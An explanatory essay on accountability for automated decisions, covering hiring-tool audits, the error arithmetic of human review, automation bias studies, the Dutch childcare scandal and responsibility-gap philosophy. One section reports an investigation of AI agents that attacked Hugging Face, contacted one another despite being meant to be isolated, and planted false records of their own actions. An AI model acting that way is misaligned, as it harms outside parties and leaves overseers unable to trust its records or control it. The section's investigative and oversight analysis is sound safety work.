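So an audit can certify compliance with a weak standard. This may be worse than having no audit if people misunderstand what it means, and some early news reports described the New York law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free from bias. The law doesn't cover disability, so an audit under it would have missed the kind of discrimination alleged over the personality tests Kyle Behm took. However, researchers could identify the weaknesses in the calculation only because the law made employers publish their figures. A city could also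 correct many of these faults by requiring employers to state whether they use a covered tool, keeping all the reports in one public archive, and having the ratio calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

New York requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them. An auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns that companies will gain undue influence over their auditors, and that auditors could pick the data or model that gives the most favorable result.

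Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still find those audits useful. But accountants follow detailed standards, need a licence, and can face lawsuits or lose their careers over a false report. AI auditors have much less guidance. As Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules largely leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A regulator could also make auditors less financially dependent on employers by assigning the auditors itself and charging employers a fee to cover the cost.

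Even an auditor the company doesn't pay may depend on it for access. Most employers in New York rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and how far they trusted their evidence. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack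 on Hugging Face*).

The investigators could reconstruct the main sequence of events from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also read the agents' written reasons for taking part, although these may not have been the real reasons.

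METR had both the messages and the agents' transcripts, so it could check one against the other. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, METR estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their message board. A lender's auditor could similarly draw a random sample of refusal letters and check that each has a matching log entry.

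Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times. About 7 percent contained false records that agents had planted about their own actions. The investigators found only small, easily recognised experiments of this kind, but could not rule out more successful tampering. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. Recording an agent's actions somewhere it can't reach is better protection.

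The transcripts were also too long for people to read in six days. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. METR found no case in which the agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI also defined the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledges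 basing some drafting and redaction decisions partly on how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

Some of the most important questions for preventing another incident remained unanswered. METR has said that a full investigation should also ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and doesn't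 need an airline's permission to examine a flight recorder or publish its findings. The reader suggested that the law should require such access and independence after serious incidents.

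## Does a human reviewer make the decision accountable?

An audit usually finds a fault after it has harmed people. Under human oversight, a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it, so they may catch the mistake before it takes effect. Dickson and the Dutch regulator that fined Uber both wanted a person involved at this stage.

Supporters expect human review to prevent some errors and to give the people affected someone to question. But a reviewer can provide one of these benefits without the other. She might correct hundreds of mistakes without ever speaking to a claimant, or sign every letter without knowing why the system refused anyone.

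### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 of them (5 percent) wrong. Human reviewers check every decision and correct 30 percent of the errors, or 150. They also wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 190 new errors. After paying for the reviews, the agency has 540 errors, a rate of 5.4 percent, which is slightly worse than the AI system's rate without review.

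If e is the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, then

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if

d > w(1 − e)/e

In the example, reviewers would have to catch more than 38 percent of the errors (0.02 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05). This becomes harder as the system improves. In the table, w stays at 2 percent.

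| System's error rate | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

A simpler test works for yes-or-no decisions. Every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 150 of 340 overrides (44 percent) were right.

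The calculation counts all errors equally. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment could reasonably accept a few extra wrongful payments to avoid some wrongful refusals. The agency also doesn't have to review every claim. Suppose the system can flag the 1,000 claims where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. The same reviewers, looking only at those claims, would correct 90 errors and create 14. The error rate would fall to about 4.2 percent, with a tenth of the reviewing.

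### Doctors working with AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Teams tended to gain when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at judging advice about it.

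The AI in those experiments is now old, but trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that doctors with AI were better than the AI alone.

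*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI system's help. Across 5,264 assisted readings, the AI's help raised their accuracy from about 83 to 91 percent. But the AI's own prediction was wrong in only 120 of these readings, or 2.3 percent. The published counts imply that the pathologists were wrong in about 370 readings where the AI was right.

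When the AI was wrong, the pathologists got the right answer in 26 of the 120 readings and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93, and they changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one in only 12. Most of the AI's errors therefore got past them because the cases were hard for people too, rather than because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A hospital that wants reviewers to catch a system's mistakes needs to know how well they do on the cases it gets wrong, which their average accuracy won't show.

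### Judges and risk scores

Judges seem less inclined to go along with a machine. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores like COMPAS, which courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The first randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

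Judges who disagreed with the score may have been right to. An analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did alone, partly because it recommended cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in other courts and found that the quality of overrides varied, with some judges outperforming the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

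Overrides can also bring back the prejudices that a score was supposed to remove. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to depart from the algorithm's advice in ways that gave black defendants longer sentences. They also found that the advice influenced judges less over time, although one would expect the opposite if judges were becoming dependent on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges have so far shown no sign of relying too much on the scores, though most of the good studies come from a few American courts.

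### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Judges have time, status and a professional duty to decide for themselves. Many reviewers have none of these, and small details of their work can affect how many errors they catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables with answers supposedly suggested by an AI, and the researchers had made some of the answers wrong. They varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct any answer they rejected, and whether accuracy earned extra pay.

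People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes mattered even more, and participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. Checking emissions tables is not a high-stakes decision, but the same incentive is common in offices. An agency discourages caseworkers from overturning a refusal if they can confirm it with one click but have to write a paragraph to reverse it.

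In hiring, reviewers can also adopt a system's bias. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Experience may not protect against such deference. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters did worse with the more accurate of two AI systems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) notes that the experienced recruiters benefited from the less accurate system but did worse than novices with the more accurate one.

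Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their normal job.

### Reviewers who were usually right

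The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, examined 32,501 scans that radiologists had read with the help of an AI tool made by Aidoc. The radiologists and the tool agreed on about 98 percent of negative scans and 94 percent of positive ones. When they disagreed, expert radiologists judged the tool correct in only 11.3 percent of cases.

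AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported earlier figures for the same scans, in which the AI was right in 23 percent of disagreements. On either figure, far more than half of the overrides were right. In the earlier figures, 3,137 scans had a clot. The AI missed about 390 of these (12.5 percent) that the radiologist identified, and the radiologist missed about 95 (3 percent) that the AI identified.

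However, the experts judged only the disagreements. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, the scan would have counted as an agreed negative. Such a study can show that reviewers' overrides are sound, but not how often reviewers fail to override the AI when they should.

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* avoids this problem by checking every reading against a reference standard. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made 7. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms (36), while the radiologists' were mostly missed clots (17), so each was well placed to correct the other. Radiologists also did well in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, where they were right in 76 of the 86 instances in which at least five of them contradicted the AI. But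 a hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan doesn't have that level of agreement to rely on.

Other doctors have been much worse at choosing when to disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's answer, which differed from theirs 499 times. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases, and 96 percent of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it in the other 104, only 32 percent of their diagnoses were correct. In the mammography study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists were right in 30 percent of their disagreements with the AI. Their accuracy was 78 percent when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28 percent when it was wrong.

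These results fit the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Northwell's radiologists were better than their tool, so their overrides usually helped, whereas the AI in the mammography study was more accurate than the radiologists. A patient who learns only that "a doctor reviews every result" can't tell whether her hospital's doctors are more accurate than its AI.

Human review at the same hospital may also change over time. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12 percent. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have been too busy to question its findings.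 Mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is too rough a measure to show whether individual readings became better or worse.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

So far, explanations have done more to change how much people trust a system than to help them find its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between teams with and without explanations.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this by giving clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems, along with diagnoses from a deliberately biased AI. The AI's advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the AI, which could have alerted them that it was relying on something irrelevant. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

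Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer 77 percent of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34 percent if it didn't. But when the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 35 percent of the time with a citation, compared with 92 percent without one. The doctors seem to have treated a citation as proof that the answer was correct. The comparison wasn't randomised, so questions with good citations may have differed in other ways. The doctors still gained overall because the model was right more often than they were.

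In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole unaided, with AI recommendations, and with a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias, in varying order. Accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions, and the chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. But the gap between participants' accuracy for black and white candidates was 27 points unaided, 17 with AI recommendations and 11 with the chart.

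This result is probably less impressive than it looks. Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A person with no bias who was right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, respectively. Chance alone could therefore account for most of the improvement, although the researchers concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter.

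### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help decide which childcare benefit applications to check for errors and fraud. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, so in principle a person examined every suspicious case before anyone lost money.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority did not tell these officials why an application had received a high score. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, but an official couldn't tell whether a family had been flagged because of citizenship or a doubtful invoice. She could only look for something wrong. Childcare benefits involved a lot of paperwork, so a careful search of an honest family's file could easily turn up a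 missing signature or a payment without a receipt. The official might then have taken this as evidence that the model was right.

The authority took an all-or-nothing approach, so a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no useful answer, because the official handling the case might not know either.

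In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

The model was only part of the cause. People wrote and applied the repayment rule, and for years the courts upheld it. Many families came under suspicion when officials themselves decided to investigate childcare agencies, so removing the algorithm would not have saved those families. But the case is strong evidence that putting an official between a model and a citizen is not enough to make a decision accountable. The officials had legal authority to clear a family, but they lacked the information they needed to judge whether the suspicion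 was reasonable or to give the parents reasons for it.

### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this kind of failure is likely wherever the law treats human oversight as the main safeguard. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that most of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding mistakes of their own, which experiments suggest people can't do reliably.

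Green argues that such a policy can be worse than useless because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer critics by saying that an official always makes the final decision. It then faces less pressure to show that the algorithm works or that it should be using one. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could review both.

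The example with 540 errors shows that an imperfect reviewer isn't always better than none. Green's standard may still be too slow for small agencies, which can't run an experiment for every tool they buy. They could rely on tests from similar agencies, though cautiously, given the differences between radiologists and ear doctors. Green's proposal also allows arrangements like Northwell's, where there is evidence that the reviewers improve the results.

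In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a situation in which the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public discussion concentrated on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

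A bank that gives a loan officer 20 seconds to confirm each refusal puts her in a similar position. Her name is on the decision, and if it turns out to be discriminatory, she is the easiest person to discipline.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people need before they feel responsible. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a support system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

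Participants with a single option felt less responsible for crashes than the others did. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six options. Only the participants with one option were more accurate than the rest. In this experiment, the support system therefore improved safety only when it gave people no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case.

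The experiment measured how responsible people felt, and that feeling can be mistaken. The participants were also not experts and faced no real consequences. In the final emergency, every available action led to a crash, so nobody could have prevented it, even if they seemed to have a choice. An employer could exploit this by giving a reviewer two options that lead to the same result, and she might accept the blame for something she could not have changed.

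### What real review requires

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the reviewer can affect. In the weakest, which they call trivial monitoring, the reviewer can only let the machine continue or stop it, like a driver whose navigation system offers only one route. In an "endpoint action", the machine does its work and the reviewer makes the final choice, for example among several routes. In an "involved interaction", the two take turns, so the reviewer can change the aims and assumptions along the way. This gives the reviewer more insight into what the machine is doing, but makes it harder to say afterwards whether the reviewer or the machine caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable.

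Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on her own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Employers have much control over whether these conditions are met. A caseworker who has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, so she will not contact a claimant to check a doubtful figure. If her manager questions every override but no confirmations, she will learn to confirm the system's decisions.

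A reviewer also needs information that the system didn't give her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. A recruiter who sees only a score of 42 can't tell whether the applicant answered badly or the software misheard an accent. If she has access to the recording, she can check. One way to reduce the score's influence would be to have her record her own view before she sees it, at least in a sample of cases.

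Another option is for the system to withhold predictions when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who each judged some patient cases alone and others with AI advice. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, which in medicine can be the more dangerous kind of error.

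The EU's AI Act will make some of these conditions a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether a recruiter can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking without an exceptional reason. Other countries are considering similar rules. Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future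 of AI governance depends on human judgment*.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A bank could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and install a prominent override button, and they might still catch only 30 percent of the errors. There is little reason to think that a warning eliminates the bias. Under a related rule in EU data protection law, a decision that gets only a token human review still counts as fully automated, but a court would still have to decide what makes a review more than token.

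Measuring how well reviewers catch errors would give the most direct evidence. A low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, so the rate alone is of little use. A deployer should have independent experts re-examine a sample of overrides and also a sample of confirmations, which the Northwell study lacked. It could also add cases with known errors, as airports do when they test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the deployer has a rough estimate of d. The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or the estimate will make reviewers look better than they are.

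Even accurate reviewers may do little for the people whose cases they handle. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually asks whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgement, and less often whether the person being judged has room to understand and question the decision. A reviewer is useful to a refused claimant if the claimant can reach her, and if she can give the reasons she actually acted on and change the result. Such a reviewer answers to the claimant for the decision even if she doesn't reduce the error rate. Some agencies might reasonably prefer 540 errors with reasons and a route to correction to 500 with neither, if claimants could get enough of the 540 corrected.

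Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their expertise through practice, which the AI takes away. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. There is some evidence of this in medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22 percent of the examinations they performed without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

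Pilots guard against losing their skills by regularly flying without the autopilot. Hospitals and agencies could likewise have reviewers decide some cases without the AI, which would also show whether their skills were declining. But if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, the patients or claimants in those cases would receive worse decisions. A safer method is to have reviewers practise on old cases with known answers, although this takes time that most employers hoped the AI would save.

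## Who answers when no one person controlled the outcome?

A reviewer who had the time and information to catch a mistake deserves some blame for missing it. But some mistakes get past careful reviewers, competent engineers and sensible managers. If everyone did their job properly, it seems unfair to blame any of them, yet the person harmed still has nobody to hold to account.

### The responsibility gap

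Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, thought learning machines would make such cases common. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
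3. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour as it operates, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or control it.
4. It will therefore do some harm for which it is unfair to blame anyone.
5. Society can't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so it has to find some other way to deal with this harm.

Matthias contrasts a candle with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The lift one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the building. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve.

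Many systems that make high-stakes decisions don't learn in this way. A lender usually fixes its model's weights before using it, so the model gives the same applicant the same score until somebody replaces it. The lender can't tell which applicants the model will get wrong, but it can estimate how many. Such estimates seem to help assign responsibility, although Matthias disagrees because they can't rule out any particular error. If a manufacturer knows that one in 1,000 of its ladders will break and sells them without a warning, people will rightly blame it for the injuries, even though it couldn't have known who would fall.

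His medical example is more persuasive. Clinics without an experienced pathologist use a program to detect lung cancer cells. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and they have been open about this. When the program diagnoses a healthy woman with cancer, she suffers serious harm, but the designers chose the less dangerous kind of error and the clinic had no better way to diagnose her.

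### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The aircraft also learns from experience, so it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted the risk that it would attack the wrong people, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. But the more freely the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less the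 officer controls whom it kills. The aircraft itself can't be held responsible unless it can be punished.

Matthias concluded that society would have to adapt to the responsibility gap, whereas Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the people it kills, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to bear responsibility themselves.

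Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose for themselves in a strong sense. He treats the weapons of his own time like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and holds their users responsible. A program that scores loan applications has far less independence than the aircraft he imagined, so his reasons for excusing the programmer and the commander do little to excuse a lender.

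### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a different explanation of why nobody answers for harm done by computers. She described four barriers that hide the people responsible or let them avoid answering. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

The first barrier is "many hands". One team may decide what a hiring model should predict, while others choose the data, train the model and monitor it after launch. They may also have started from another company's general-purpose model. If the finished tool is biased, the fault could lie with that company, with the team that used its model for an unsuitable purpose, or with several groups at once.

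The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. As testing tools improve, mistakes they would have caught start to look careless rather than unavoidable. Machine learning makes the excuse more believable, since even a well-made model gets some cases wrong.

The third is using the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because each helps to cause the harm but neither intends it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can say it is performing as expected. If the patient objects that an average doesn't excuse the mistake in her case, they can call that mistake a bug. Both responses draw attention away from the people who decided that 94 percent was good enough.

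Nissenbaum's last barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products, including trade secrets that keep auditors out, but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what the products do.

Nissenbaum's barriers differ from Matthias's gap because they can protect people who deserve blame, so better investigation can help. Matthias describes cases in which nobody deserves blame, however much an investigator finds out. A full audit trail would probably show who made the mistake that put somebody else's missed payment on the loan applicant's file, but in the case of the healthy woman diagnosed with cancer, it might show only that everyone had acted reasonably.

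Cooper and colleagues think people can weaken the barriers, because they come from how companies make and sell software rather than from anything essential to it. Their example is unfair discrimination by algorithms. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for it and correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable result of statistics.

### Is there really a gap?

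Some philosophers deny that Matthias's gap exists. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the concept incoherent and a distraction from control gaps, which concern how much control people have over these systems. A hospital that sees the problem as missing blame might look for someone to take it, but one that sees the problem as missing control should change the system or stop using it. Others think too many people are responsible rather than too few, since developers, managers and regulators all contributed to the harm, even if each denies that it was mainly their fault.

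A common reply is that someone chose to use the system. A bank may not control each decision its model makes, but it chose to buy the model, set the cut-off and let it refuse people. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* makes a related proposal that, when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should be allocated according to who controlled its preconditions and who expected to benefit. A bank that saved money by replacing its loan officers with a model would be an obvious candidate for responsibility.

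This reply works well against a reckless or greedy deployer but less well against a careful one. Suppose a clinic tests a diagnostic program, finds that it makes half as many mistakes as the available doctors, and starts using it. The clinic made the right choice, so it is hard to blame, and a patient whom the program misdiagnoses may have nobody to blame. The gap is therefore most likely to remain where the case for using AI is strongest. But the clinic can owe the patient an explanation, a new examination and money even if it did nothing wrong.

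People might also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooked "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would answer Sparrow's worry that holding the commander responsible would be unfair, provided the commander could really refuse.

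It is less clear that a person can become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. A mother can promise to pay for any window her son breaks, but this doesn't make her guilty of breaking one. A volunteer can still take on the duty to explain what happened, face the victims and accept a penalty, which may be enough for most practical purposes. But it matters who volunteers. A hospital's chief executive can refuse to sign for a system she thinks is unsafe, or demand changes first. A junior doctor whose contract makes her responsible for the system's output can do neither, and she is likely to take the blame for her superiors' decisions.

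### Putting the machine on trial

Dickson suggested in an article for The Next Web that cars and robots might be able to stand trial for their actions if engineers one day built AI as capable as a human brain.

Sparrow considers how an army might punish a robot. It could dock the robot's wages if it had any, restrict its movements, send electric shocks through its sensors or destroy it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, there would be much less reason to replace soldiers with robots, because a robot's death would matter as much as a soldier's.

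Accountability involves more than punishment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what a software agent would need in order to give an account of its conduct, demand accounts from other agents and use the process to improve. A program could answer a forum's questions, and it could respond to the threat of sanctions if its developers had built it to prioritize goals for which it might be sanctioned.

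This could be useful when many AI agents work together and one has to find out why another failed. It would be less useful to a person the agents harmed, because the account might not be faithful and a sanction that changes a program's behaviour is closer to a repair than a punishment. That person would also need to know who decided to run the program and whether they would do so again.

A machine could pay compensation only if it owned something. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The Commission didn't adopt the idea. The proposal wasn't absurd, since companies have legal personality without being human, but it could have recreated Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability. A manufacturer could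 have given each robot a small fund and, once the money ran out, told victims that their claim was against the robot.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail even without machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated method based on a division by 26 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits.

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, based each fortnight's unemployment benefit on what a person had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records covered the whole year. Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

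Suppose, with simplified rules, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was on benefits | Her real position | With averaging |
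|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

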